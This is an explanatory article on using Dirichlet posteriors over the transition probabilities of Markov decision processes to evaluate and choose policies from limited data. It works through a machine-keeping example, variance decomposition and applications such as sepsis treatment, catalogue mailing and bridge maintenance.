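# Dirichlet posteriors over Markov decision processes: choosing policies from limited data

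## Markov decision processes and estimates from few observations

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, a decision-maker observes the state of a system, picks an action and receives a reward. The system then moves at random to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s, and it is now used in fields as different as ecology and intensive care. It is also the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning to act over many steps.

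Textbook methods for finding a good policy in an MDP require the transition probabilities, which often have to be estimated from a small number of past records. Using the observed frequencies as the estimates hides how uncertain they are. A Bayesian analyst instead uses the records to compute a probability distribution over the possible values of the transition probabilities. When the number of states is finite, the standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. Drawing one such list for every pair of state and action gives a complete candidate MDP, and the analyst can check how well a proposed policy would perform in many of these candidates.

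### States, actions and value

A finite MDP has S states and A actions. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the system will be in state s′ at the next step if the decision-maker takes action a in state s. The reward r(s, a) is the immediate payoff. A reward that arrives t steps from now is worth γ^t times its face value, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, an income of 1 per period forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

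A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Under a fixed policy, the choice depends only on the current state, and the rule never changes. The rule may be randomised, in which case π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Under an adaptive policy, the choice may also depend on everything observed since deployment. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "stationary" and "history-dependent" for much the same distinction.

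The value of a policy, written V(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards that it earns from state s onwards in a given MDP. This value depends on the MDP, and someone with limited data does not know which MDP is the real one.

For a fixed policy, value obeys a simple consistency condition, the Bellman equation. The value of a state equals its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of wherever the system goes next:

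V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s, s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′. T(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy, which averages P(s′ | s, a) over the actions the policy might take, and r(s) is the reward averaged in the same way. There is one such equation per state, and all of them are linear. Stacking the values into a vector v, the rewards into a vector r and the probabilities into an S × S matrix T gives v = r + γTv. Moving the last term to the left and inverting gives the solution that Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, rely on throughout:

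v = (I − γT)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists when γ is below 1. It equals the series I + γT + γ²T² + …, and its entry for the states s and s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ for a system that starts in s, with later visits discounted. So a computer can evaluate any fixed policy in a known finite MDP exactly, by solving one set of linear equations. Finding the best policy is also routine when the MDP is known. Value iteration, the classic method, applies a version of the Bellman equation with a maximum over actions again and again until the values settle.

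### From counts to a model

Now suppose the analyst doesn't know P but has a dataset of transitions, each recording a state, the action taken there, and the state that followed. (Analysts commonly treat the rewards as known, since they often define them.) Let n(s, a, s′) be the number of times action a in state s led to s′, and n(s, a) the total number of times action a was taken in state s. The natural estimate of P(s′ | s, a) is the observed frequency, n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a). This is called the maximum-likelihood estimate because no other choice of probabilities would have made the recorded data more probable, and the MDP built from these frequencies is the maximum-likelihood model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same construction, which they call the "empirical MDP".

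The data are spread thinly because each pair of a state and an action has its own distribution over next states. With S states and A actions, there are S × A distributions to estimate, each with up to S possible outcomes. Valdettaro and Faisal apply their method to intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, which earlier researchers had grouped into 752 states and 25 treatment options. That makes 18,800 pairs and just over 14 million probabilities. They exclude any action with fewer than five recorded uses in a given state. For an action with exactly five recorded uses, the maximum-likelihood model gives zero probability to at least 747 of the 752 possible next states. Wang and colleagues let the probabilities change from one time step to the next, which multiplies the number of distributions by the number of steps.

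If nobody tried an action in a state, n(s, a) is zero and the formula gives no estimate. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) leave such actions out in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, on the grounds that past behaviour in most real applications varied a lot. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead accepts that uncertainty about actions outside the data stays large, and plans for it.

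### A machine with four recorded transitions

A small example shows how limited data can affect a decision. Someone owns a machine that earns 1 in each period it runs. It survives to the next period with probability θ, which the owner does not know, and otherwise it breaks for good. The discount factor is 0.9. The owner has records of four transitions from machines of the same make, three survivals and one break, and can either keep the machine or sell it immediately for 2.7. Benyamine and colleagues illustrate their theory with the same two-state process, but without the option to sell.

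If the owner keeps the machine, only two states matter, "running" and "broken". A broken machine earns nothing and stays broken, so its value is 0. The Bellman equation for a running one is V = 1 + 0.9θV, and hence

V = 1 / (1 − 0.9θ)

The observed survival frequency is 0.75, which gives a value of about 3.08 for keeping the machine. That is more than 2.7, so keeping it is the better choice under the maximum-likelihood model.

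With only four observations, one different outcome could have reversed the decision. Keeping the machine is better than selling it when θ is above roughly 0.70, and the estimate of 0.75 is only 0.05 higher, while each observation shifts the frequency by 0.25. If one of the three survivals had been a break, the frequency would have been 0.5 and the value 1.82, and selling would have looked clearly better. If the one break had been a survival, the machine would never break under the estimated model and would be worth 10.

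Three survivals in four also leave a wide range of θ plausible. The chance of exactly that record is 42% if θ is 0.75, 25% if θ is 0.5, and 29% if θ is 0.9. The value of the machine is 1.82 if θ is 0.5 and 5.26 if θ is 0.9.

A subtler problem is that value is not a linear function of θ. Raising θ from 0.75 to 0.85 adds 1.18 to the value, while lowering it to 0.65 subtracts only 0.67, so errors in the two directions do not cancel. Suppose that θ is 0.75 and that many owners each collect four transitions and estimate the value in the same way. Their observed frequencies average 0.75, but their estimated values average about 4.91, against a true value of 3.08. Most of the excess comes from the nearly one-third of owners who happen to see four survivals and conclude that the machine never fails. *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the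 general point that value estimates are usually biased even when the estimated probabilities are not.

The same paper adds that the estimated probabilities can also be biased if the number of observations depends on their outcomes. For example, suppose an owner follows one machine until it breaks and then estimates θ from the observed frequency. If θ is 0.75, the estimate averages about 0.54.

### Does more data make the problem go away?

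Four observations is an extreme case. The difficulty shrinks as the dataset grows, but more slowly than one might hope. The best evidence comes from Mannor and colleagues, who had the records of a mail-order clothing catalogue, covering 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations. They sorted customers into 64 states by how recently and how often they had bought and how much they had spent. In each mailing period, the firm chose whether to send a customer a catalogue. The researchers treated the model estimated from the full database as the truth, split the customers at random into 250 groups, and estimated a separate model from each group's roughly 657,000 observations.

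Each state had around 10,000 observations, which is plenty by most standards, and the average error in a transition probability was about 0.0006. Yet the estimated value of the firm's own mailing policy, $28.54 per customer in the full data, varied between groups with a standard deviation of $0.97. The 95% interval ran from $26.59 to $30.49, a width of about 14% of the value. Some of this spread comes from the rewards, which the researchers also had to estimate because customers' spending varies.

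Small errors in T grow because of the matrix inverse. An error enters the calculation again at every future step, and when γ is close to 1, later steps are barely discounted. In a further test with groups of about 1.6 million observations, the average bias was 0.12% of the value at a discount factor of 0.5 and 2.38% at 0.996. The standard deviation was less sensitive to the discount factor, staying between 3% and 4% of the value up to 0.991 and reaching 5.26% at 0.996.

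Extra data also reduced the error more slowly than the usual square-root rule would suggest. In *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, an earlier study of the same firm, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) increased the data from 0.66 million to 16.26 million transitions per group, about 25 times as many. The relative error fell from 6.4% to 2.9%, whereas the rule predicts a fivefold drop.

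### Two kinds of uncertainty

The machine's owner faces two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the chance variation in the return that would remain if the MDP were known exactly. Even if the owner knew that θ was exactly 0.75, they couldn't predict how long this particular machine would last, because a quarter of such machines break after their first period and earn 1 in total, while a few run for decades. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which MDP is the true one, in this case about θ. More data reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

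In their survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) use two thought experiments to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic variation. In the first, a fixed policy runs many times in one MDP, and the variation in its returns is aleatoric (they call it "internal"). In the second, the same policy runs many times in each of several MDPs, drawn from a distribution that reflects what the data leave uncertain. The variation between the average returns of these MDPs is epistemic ("parametric"). Which kind matters more depends on the decision-maker's situation. Aleatoric variation can average out for a catalogue firm with over a million customers, but not for the owner of a single machine.

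The second experiment draws MDPs from a distribution obtained with Bayes's rule. The analyst starts with a prior, a set of weights for how plausible each possible value of the unknown probabilities was before the data came in. The analyst then multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed data under that value and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior.

Suppose θ can only be 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, and the owner initially considers the three equally plausible. Multiplying these equal weights by the probability of three survivals in four under each value (25%, 42% and 29%) and rescaling gives posterior weights of about 26%, 44% and 30%. The frequency estimate of 0.75 is still the most probable value, but there is a 26% probability that selling is right. That probability depends on the choice of candidates and their equal starting weights as well as on the four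 observations. A realistic analysis has to allow every θ between 0 and 1, and in a larger MDP every possible list of next-state probabilities for each state and action.

### Three questions for one dataset

Someone may want to know the value of a fixed policy, perhaps the one a hospital follows today, before relying on it. Wang and colleagues argue that a single estimate is not enough, since a policy may look better than another only because of statistical noise. In the machine example, this means estimating both the value of keeping the machine and the range of plausible values.

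The decision-maker must now use the data to choose which of many fixed policies to deploy. Estimation error does more harm here, because the policy with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose value was overestimated. Mannor and colleagues give a minimal example with two actions that are both worth exactly zero on average and whose values are estimated from noisy samples. The higher of the two estimates is above zero on average.

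An agent that keeps learning as it acts adds each new outcome to its initial dataset, and this can change what it does next. An action may therefore be worth taking partly for the information it provides. For example, an owner who runs the machine for one more period earns 1 and also gets a fifth observation.

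## The Dirichlet posterior over transition probabilities

With only three candidate values of θ, the machine's owner could compute a posterior by hand. To allow every possible value of θ, or every possible list of next-state probabilities in a larger MDP, we need a probability density. The Dirichlet distribution provides one, and updating it with data only requires addition.

### The density and its moments

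Take one state and one action, and let p₁, …, p_K be the unknown probabilities of its K possible next states. They are non-negative and sum to one. A Dirichlet distribution over such lists has one positive parameter for each outcome, α₁, …, α_K, and its density is

f(p) = [Γ(α₀) / (Γ(α₁) ⋯ Γ(α_K))] × p₁^(α₁−1) ⋯ p_K^(α_K−1)

where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. Γ is the gamma function, which equals (n − 1)! at a whole number n. The term in square brackets is a constant that makes the density integrate to one. If every α is 1, the density is flat and all lists are equally plausible. With two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution is the same as the better-known Beta distribution, written Beta(α₁, α₂).

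The mean and variance of each probability have simple formulas:

mean: m_i = α_i / α₀

variance: m_i(1 − m_i) / (α₀ + 1)

The proportions among the parameters therefore determine the means m_i, and their total α₀ determines how tightly the distribution clusters around them. The covariance between two of the probabilities is −m_i m_j / (α₀ + 1), which is negative because a higher probability for one next state leaves less for the others.

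Because a Dirichlet distribution has a single total for all the outcomes, an analyst who has chosen the expected probabilities cannot set their variances separately. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (Silver, 1963) gives an example with four next states. The analyst expects probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and has a separate opinion about the variance of each. The least-squares compromise is a total of 47, with parameters of 5, 9, 14 and 19. The analyst wanted a variance of 0.001 for the third probability, but these parameters give about 0.0044. Silver looked for a more flexible distribution that would be equally easy to update and did not find one.

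Silver's report grew out of a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is one of the earliest works to put the Dirichlet distribution, which he called the "multidimensional Beta", over the rows of a transition matrix. Earlier statisticians had mostly looked for single best estimates of the transition probabilities. Martin's book on the subject, *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), began as a 1965 thesis at the same university. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), a paper on planning in unknown MDPs, refers readers to Martin for the details of the Bayesian formulation.

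### Updating by adding counts

Suppose the dataset contains n_i transitions to next state i. For given values of p, the probability of those transitions is proportional to p₁^n₁ ⋯ p_K^n_K. Bayes's rule multiplies this by the prior density:

prior × likelihood ∝ Π p_i^(α_i−1) × Π p_i^(n_i)

= Π p_i^(α_i+n_i−1)

The last line is again a Dirichlet density, with parameters α_i + n_i. Statisticians call such a prior conjugate because the posterior has the same form. The prior parameters act like observed counts, so they are called pseudo-counts, or "pseudo-observations" in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), though they need not be whole numbers. As *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, the posterior depends only on the starting prior and the transition counts, so the order of the transitions doesn't matter.

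If n is the total number of observations, the posterior mean is (α_i + n_i) / (α₀ + n). This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency, with weights α₀ and n, so the choice of pseudo-counts matters most where data are scarce.

The machine's owner can now allow every θ. A uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and adding three survivals and one break gives Beta(4, 2), whose density is 20θ³(1 − θ). The mean is 4/6, or 2/3, and the variance is (2/3 × 1/3) / 7, or about 0.032. The density peaks at the observed frequency of 0.75, but the mean is lower because the prior adds one imaginary survival and one imaginary break.

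Under Beta(4, 2), the probability that θ is below the break-even point of roughly 0.70 is 53%, about twice the 26% from the three-candidate calculation. Only the prior differs between the two calculations. Even so, the 53% doesn't show that selling is better, because the machine's value is not linear in θ.

If the owner had ten or a hundred times as many records, with the same proportion of survivals, the posterior would be much narrower:

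| Survivals | Posterior | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Probability that θ is below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | Beta(4, 2) | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.178 | 53% |
| 30 of 40 | Beta(31, 11) | 0.738 | 0.0045 | 0.067 | 27% |
| 300 of 400 | Beta(301, 101) | 0.749 | 0.00047 | 0.022 | 1% |

Between 40 and 400 observations, the standard deviation falls by a factor of about 3.1, close to the square root of ten. It falls by a smaller factor between 4 and 40 because at 4 observations the two pseudo-counts make up a third of the total and already narrow the distribution.

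### Predicting the next state

To predict a single transition, the analyst averages the unknown probability over the posterior, which gives the posterior mean:

P(s′ | s, a, data) = (α(s, a, s′) + n(s, a, s′)) / (α₀(s, a) + n(s, a))

For the machine, the posterior mean probability of surviving the next period is 2/3. The mean model is the MDP whose transition probabilities are the posterior means.

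The mean model gives the right probability for one step but not for a sequence of steps that depend on the same unknown θ. In the mean model, the machine survives two periods with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44%. Under the posterior, surviving the first period provides a fifth observation, which turns Beta(4, 2) into Beta(5, 2) and raises the probability of surviving the second to 5/7. The probability of surviving both is therefore 2/3 × 5/7, or about 48%.

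### From one row to a whole MDP

The next-state probabilities for one state and action form a row of the transition matrix for that action. The usual posterior over whole MDPs is the product of the Dirichlet distributions for all the rows:

p(P | data) = Π over all (s, a) of Dirichlet(α(s, a, ·) + n(s, a, ·))

*Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) uses this product for problems with few states. The machine needs only one factor, for the "running" state, since a broken machine is certain to stay broken.

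The product form assumes that the rows are independent, so knowing the true probabilities in one row would not help the analyst estimate those in any other. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe this as a common assumption. It is part of the prior, and rows that are independent in the prior remain independent in the posterior because each recorded transition provides evidence about only one row. Probabilities within a row are still dependent because they must sum to one.

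Under the independence assumption, data about one row do not change the posterior for any other row. Suppose a hospital has a thousand records of one dose of a drug and none of a slightly larger dose. A doctor would expect the two to have similar effects, but under the product posterior, the distribution for the larger dose remains the same as its prior. The same is true of neighbouring states, such as two groups of patients whose blood pressure differs by a few points. When an analyst has good reason to think that rows are alike, one remedy is what Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call parameter tying, in which several unknown probabilities share one posterior.

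*Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making* (Varetti, Torzoni and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can simplify a problem. It describes a digital twin of a railway bridge at Hörnefors in Sweden, which is a virtual model that takes in sensor data from the bridge, and tests it on simulated data. The bridge can be undamaged or have one of six levels of damage in one of six regions, which makes 37 states. The manager can do nothing, restrict the line to lighter trains, or carry out a minor or full repair. A separate Dirichlet distribution for each pair of state and action would mean 148 distributions and 5,476 parameters.

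The researchers instead assumed that the chance of the damage changing by zero, one or two levels depends on the action but not on the current level. They also treated a full repair as certain to work. That leaves three Dirichlet distributions with three parameters each. The prior for doing nothing has parameters (10, 7, 4), which become (10, 8, 4) when the twin registers a deterioration of one level. This observation changes the forecast for every level of damage at which the bridge can still deteriorate. Varetti and colleagues argue that such pooling is reasonable when the action matters much more than the current damage, or when there are too few data to estimate each state separately. If badly damaged concrete deteriorates faster, the pooled posterior will concentrate around an average rate that is wrong for most states.

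The twin updates its counts while it operates, whereas an analyst with a fixed dataset updates once. It also plans with the single most probable set of transition probabilities rather than drawing models from the posterior.

### Drawing a sampled model

Producing a sampled model from the product posterior takes three steps.

1. For a given state and action, draw an independent number y_i for each next state i from a gamma distribution whose shape parameter is the posterior count α_i + n_i and whose scale is 1.
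2. Divide each y_i by the sum of all of them. The resulting list is a draw from the Dirichlet distribution for that row.
3. Repeat for every other state and action.

A gamma variable with shape 4 and scale 1 has the same distribution as the total waiting time for four random events that happen at an average rate of one per unit of time. To sample θ for the machine, the owner draws one gamma variable with shape 4 and another with shape 2. If the draws are 3.1 and 1.9, the sampled θ is 3.1 / (3.1 + 1.9), or 0.62. A second pair of 4.4 and 1.1 would give 0.80. A gamma variable with shape k has mean k and standard deviation √k, so its relative variation shrinks as k grows. This is why rows with plenty of data vary much less from one sampled model to the next than rows with little data.

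Silver credits the gamma method to James Mosimann, a statistician then working on the same distribution. He compares it with a method that builds the row from a chain of Beta draws. For K next states, the gamma method needs K gamma draws and the chain needs 2K − 2. A complete model takes up to one gamma draw for each transition probability, which would mean millions of draws for an MDP as large as the sepsis one. The draws are independent, so a computer can make them in parallel.

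### Uncertain probabilities and random transitions

A simulation involves both draws from the Dirichlet distribution, each of which is a list of probabilities, and transitions, which are moves to a single state. The two are easy to confuse. In Silver's description, the analyst draws one value for each transition probability, holds those values fixed while the process runs, and then starts again with a new draw.

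Drawing a new θ in every period of a single run would be a mistake. Each period would then have a survival probability of 2/3 regardless of earlier outcomes, so the simulation would reproduce the mean model. The results would reflect only aleatoric uncertainty and omit the owner's epistemic uncertainty.

### Confidence regions and the bootstrap

A frequentist treats θ as a fixed unknown number and does not assign probabilities to its possible values. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated datasets, whatever that value is. For three survivals in four, the standard exact method gives an interval from 0.19 to 0.99. The middle 95% of the Beta(4, 2) posterior runs from 0.28 to 0.95, so θ lies in that range with 95% probability, given these four records and the uniform prior.

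The posterior interval is narrower than the confidence interval partly because the prior adds information, so someone who rejects the prior has no reason to accept the narrower interval. Accepting the prior also gives an analyst a weight for every value of θ, which makes it possible to average over θ or draw from the posterior. A confidence region has no such weights, so an analyst who has only the region can look for the worst case within it but can't compute an average without further assumptions.

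The bootstrap comes closer to the posterior in practice, since it also produces many alternative models. In its simplest form, it draws a new dataset of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and recomputes the frequencies. With four records, the new frequency can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. About 32% of the new datasets contain no break, and in the resulting models the machine never breaks. By contrast, the Beta(4, 2) posterior puts only about 0.1% of its probability on values of θ above 0.99.

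The bootstrap and the posterior differ most for outcomes that never occurred. If all four records were survivals, every bootstrap dataset would consist of four survivals, and the bootstrap would show no uncertainty. The posterior would be Beta(5, 1), which has a mean of 0.83 and still allows for breaks. With 300 survivals in 400 records, the two methods almost agree, and both give a standard deviation of 0.022.

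### Why the data-collecting policy drops out

The records in a dataset usually come from people or programs that were choosing actions for their own reasons. One might expect the analyst to need a model of those choices. Let b_t be the rule by which the action at step t was chosen, and h_t the recorded history up to that point. Given the starting state, the probability of the whole record is

Π over t of b_t(a_t | h_t) × P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

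The b_t factors do not contain the unknown transition probabilities, so they multiply the weight of every candidate MDP by the same amount, and normalizing the posterior cancels them. In *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, the data come from a policy that may change at every step, and the posterior over transition probabilities has no term for that policy. The policy still affects how many records each action has.

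The same cancellation applies to the decision to stop collecting data. Suppose one owner plans to watch a single machine until it breaks, and it survives three periods and breaks in the fourth. Another owner watches four machines for one period each, and three survive. The probabilities of their data are θ³(1 − θ) and 4θ³(1 − θ). The factor of 4 cancels, so both owners get the posterior Beta(4, 2).

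This is consistent with the earlier finding that watching one machine until it breaks biases the observed frequency. The bias describes an average over the many datasets that the same θ could have produced, while the posterior compares how well different values of θ account for the one dataset the owner has. A posterior mean can also be too high or too low on average for a particular θ, so the cancellation does not guarantee unbiased estimates.

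The starting state can also provide information about the transition probabilities. Silver considers a process that had been running for a long time before recording began. The probability of first observing it in a given state then depends on the transition probabilities, which adds a factor to the likelihood that does not cancel. The effect may be slight. In his example, an unidentified mouse moves between two cages, and the two candidate mice spend 7/16 and 4/9 of their time in the first cage, so finding the mouse there at the start is barely any evidence of which mouse it is.

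A more serious exception arises when the choice of action depended on something missing from the dataset. Suppose doctors gave a stronger drug to patients who looked worse in ways the recorded state doesn't capture. Outcomes under the stronger drug then come mostly from sicker patients, so the counts make the drug look worse than it is. The probability of the doctors' choices depends on a hidden condition that also affects the next state, so the factors no longer separate. More records of the same kind would concentrate the posterior around the wrong transition probabilities.

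## Evaluating one policy across sampled models

Each model drawn from the posterior is an ordinary MDP with known transition probabilities, so an analyst can calculate a fixed policy's value in it exactly. Doing this for many sampled models gives a distribution of values for the policy. The average is the policy's posterior expected value, and the spread shows how uncertain the policy's value is given the limited data.

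### From sampled models to a distribution of values

The calculation has three steps.

1. Draw N complete models from the posterior.
2. In each model, average the transition probabilities over the actions the policy might take, which gives a matrix T, and solve v = (I − γT)⁻¹ r.
3. Collect the N values for the starting state of interest. Their mean estimates the posterior expected value, their variance estimates the epistemic variance, and the sorted list gives the percentiles. With 1,000 models, the 100th smallest value estimates the tenth percentile.

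The policy stays the same in all N models. If the analyst instead found the best policy for each model and averaged those values, the result would be the expected value for someone who learns the true probabilities before choosing. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state uses only one row per state, so the analyst doesn't need to sample the others. In the sepsis problem, this cuts the gamma draws per model from about 14 million to about 566,000.

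The two values of θ sampled earlier for the machine, 0.62 and 0.80, make it worth 2.26 and 3.57 to an owner who keeps it. This example is simple enough to work out the whole distribution without sampling. The value 1 / (1 − 0.9θ) is the sum of 0.9^k θ^k over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the average of θ^k under the Beta(4, 2) posterior is 20 / ((k + 4)(k + 5)). The posterior expected value is therefore

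Σ 0.9^k × 20 / ((k + 4)(k + 5)) ≈ 3.00

The epistemic variance is about 2.0, and the standard deviation is 1.42. There is a 10% probability that θ is below 0.416, so the tenth percentile of the value is about 1.60. The median is 2.61 and the ninetieth percentile is 4.97. The average is above the sale price of 2.7 and the median is below it, because the high values lie much further from the median than the low ones.

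This skew is a reason to report percentiles as well as the mean and standard deviation. The usual interval of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean would be 0.22 to 5.77, which includes impossible values because a running machine always earns at least 1. The middle 95% of the posterior lies between 1.34 and 6.78.

These percentiles describe the value, which is already an average over the luck of individual runs. The return from a single machine varies more.

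### Splitting the variance

To include the luck of individual runs, the analyst also needs the variance of the return within each model. Matthew Sobel published an exact formula for it in 1982. Let G(s) be the return from state s, the random discounted sum of rewards whose expectation is V(s). After one step, the return equals r(s) + γG(s′). Some of its variance comes from not knowing which state will be next, and the rest is the variance of the return from that state onwards, multiplied by γ²:

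Var G(s) = c(s) + γ² Σ T(s, s′) Var G(s′)

c(s) = Σ T(s, s′) (r(s) + γV(s′))² − V(s)²

This has the same form as the Bellman equation, with c in place of the reward and γ² in place of γ. The solution is (I − γ²T)⁻¹ c, so solving one more set of linear equations gives the variance for every state. For the machine, the variance simplifies to 0.81θ(1 − θ)V² / (1 − 0.81θ).

The law of total variance then combines the results from different models:

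Var G = Var over models of (V) + average over models of (Var G within the model)

The first term is the epistemic variance and the second is the aleatoric variance. Algorithm 1 in Valdettaro and Faisal's paper estimates both. For each sampled model, it solves for the values, uses them to compute c, and solves for the variances of the return. The mean of the N values estimates the posterior expected value. The variance of those values, with N − 1 in the denominator, estimates the epistemic variance, and the mean of the N return variances estimates the aleatoric variance.

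The two sampled machines have values of 2.26 and 3.57 and return variances of 1.96 and 4.70. From these alone, the algorithm would give an expected value of 2.92, an aleatoric variance of 3.33 and an epistemic variance of 0.86. The exact figures are 3.00, about 3.3 and about 2.0. The first two estimates, which are averages, happen to be close, but two draws are far too few to estimate the epistemic variance, which measures how much the values spread across machines.

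The exact total variance is about 5.3, of which 38% is epistemic. If the owner had 40 records with the same proportion of survivals, the epistemic variance would fall to about 0.33. The aleatoric variance would rise slightly, to about 3.65, because the posterior would no longer give much weight to machines that break almost at once, whose returns are predictable.

Valdettaro and Faisal checked this behaviour in a gridworld, a small artificial problem in which an agent moves between squares to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. At each step, the agent has a fixed probability of being pushed down, whichever way it tries to go. The researchers collected data by placing the agent in random squares and taking random actions. They made each smaller dataset a subset of the larger ones, so that a larger dataset always contained more information. They then evaluated the policy that was best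 under the maximum-likelihood model. Epistemic uncertainty became small as the dataset grew, at every push probability. Aleatoric uncertainty remained, and it was higher when a push was more likely.

They ran the same test on a method that Festor and colleagues proposed in 2021, which trains several neural networks to predict the distribution of returns and treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. By the end of training, the disagreement was always small, even with 25 recorded transitions in a problem that has 80 possible ones. The networks had all learned from the same maximum-likelihood model, so their disagreement measured how far training had progressed, not how well the data determined the transition probabilities.

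Splitting the variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts is less informative in some problems, such as the sepsis application. There, the reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if the patient dies, and the discount factor is 0.999. The return is therefore almost binary, and the value is close to the probability of survival, p. The variance of a binary outcome is p(1 − p), so the aleatoric variance adds little once a doctor knows the average value. The epistemic variance is still useful because it measures how uncertain the estimate of p is given the data.

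### How many models to draw

The computing time for a direct solution grows with the cube of the number of states. For 752 states, the cube is about 425 million, which a modern computer handles easily, even when the calculation is repeated a thousand times. Ten times as many states would take a thousand times as long. Valdettaro and Faisal point out that the analyst could then solve the Bellman equation by repeated approximation, with a small loss of accuracy.

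The error from using a finite number of models shrinks with the square root of N. For the machine, the standard error of the average is 1.42 / √N, or about 0.045 with 1,000 models. Valdettaro and Faisal also derive a guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded quantities. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, no value is larger than V_max = r_max / (1 − γ). The estimated average is then within ε of the true posterior average, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

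N ≥ 2 V_max² ln(2/δ) / ε²

This bound holds for any posterior, but it is very cautious because it allows for values spread across the whole possible range. It requires about 74,000 models to estimate the machine's value to within 0.1 with 95% probability, whereas about 770 would be enough given the actual variance. With a discount factor of 0.999, rewards of up to 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, the bound is above seven trillion models. A more practical approach is to compute the standard error from the sampled values and keep drawing models until the error is small enough.

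### Simulated trajectories, and when to call a clinician

An analyst can also simulate the policy in each sampled model instead of solving the linear equations. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, used simulation to explain the decisions of a system that hands difficult cases to a clinician. They assume that a trained policy recommends treatments and that the transition probabilities change over time, so each time step has its own Dirichlet posterior.

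At each step, the system decides whether to follow the trained policy or defer to the clinician. The researchers draw K sequences of models. For each sequence, they work backwards from the last step to calculate the value of deferring now, less a penalty for using the clinician's time, and the value of following the trained policy now. Both values allow for deferrals at later steps. The system defers if deferring is better in more than a chosen fraction of the sampled models.

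In a diabetes simulator with 13 blood-glucose states and 25 treatments, the system deferred 40% of the time and achieved an average value of 36.9. The simulated clinician alone achieved 34.2 and the trained policy alone 13.2. Using a single sampled model instead of K barely changed the value (36.7), but in one of two case studies with HIV patient records, it reduced the value from 14.8 to 9.3. The posterior in those studies used normal distributions instead of Dirichlet ones because the HIV measurements are continuous.

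When the system defers, it also gives the clinician a breakdown of the variance, which Joshi and colleagues estimate from simulated trajectories. In one example from the diabetes simulator, the total variance was 3,418 and the epistemic part was only 34, or 1%. They conclude that more data would help little and that the clinician may need to intervene carefully. However, their epistemic term covers only uncertainty about transition probabilities at the step where the system defers. The other term includes uncertainty about the probabilities at later steps, which more data would also reduce, so the true epistemic share is probably higher than 1%.

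Valdettaro and Faisal argue that the exact solution is more efficient when the probabilities are the same at every step. A simulation must stop after some number of steps T, and omitting the later rewards can cause an error of up to γ^T V_max. With a discount factor of 0.999, rewards of up to 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, each trajectory needs at least 13,800 steps to bring this error alone within the tolerance. At about 14,500 steps, the error still takes up half of the tolerance, so the Hoeffding bound requires four times as many sampled models as it would with the full tolerance. Simulation is a better choice when the discount factor is lower or there are too many states to solve the equations.

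### Why the average is not the value in the mean model

Evaluating the policy once, in the mean model, would be much quicker. For the machine, this gives 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 2/3) = 2.50, well below the posterior average of 3.00. Based on that value, selling the machine for 2.7 would seem better than keeping it.

The two differ because the value adds up the chances of surviving runs of every length, and the mean model understates that chance for any run of two or more periods.

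The value of a policy is a sum over possible paths, and the probability of each path is a product of transition probabilities. If the rows are independent and no path uses an uncertain row more than once, the average of each product equals the product of the averages, so the mean model gives the correct average value. If a path uses the same row twice, the two factors depend on the same unknown numbers, and the average of their product generally differs from the product of their averages.

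In *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) formally state that a policy's average value over the posterior equals its value in the mean model if the transition rows are independent and the process never visits a state twice in an episode. A Dirichlet prior with a positive pseudo-count for every next state violates the second condition because it allows the process to return to any state.

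They add that any problem with a fixed number of steps can meet the condition if the analyst makes the time step part of the state. This removes the loops, since "running in period 1" and "running in period 2" become different states. But if the machine has the same θ in both periods, the rows for those two states are identical rather than independent, so the mean model still gives the wrong average. It gives the right one only if the analyst assigns each time step an independent posterior, as Joshi and colleagues do. That is a different assumption about the world, and it leaves less data for each row.

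### One model for each trajectory

The earlier warning against redrawing θ in every period applies to any MDP with constant transition probabilities. If each step uses a newly drawn row, that row is independent of the history, so the next state follows the posterior mean probabilities and the expected return equals the policy's value in the mean model.

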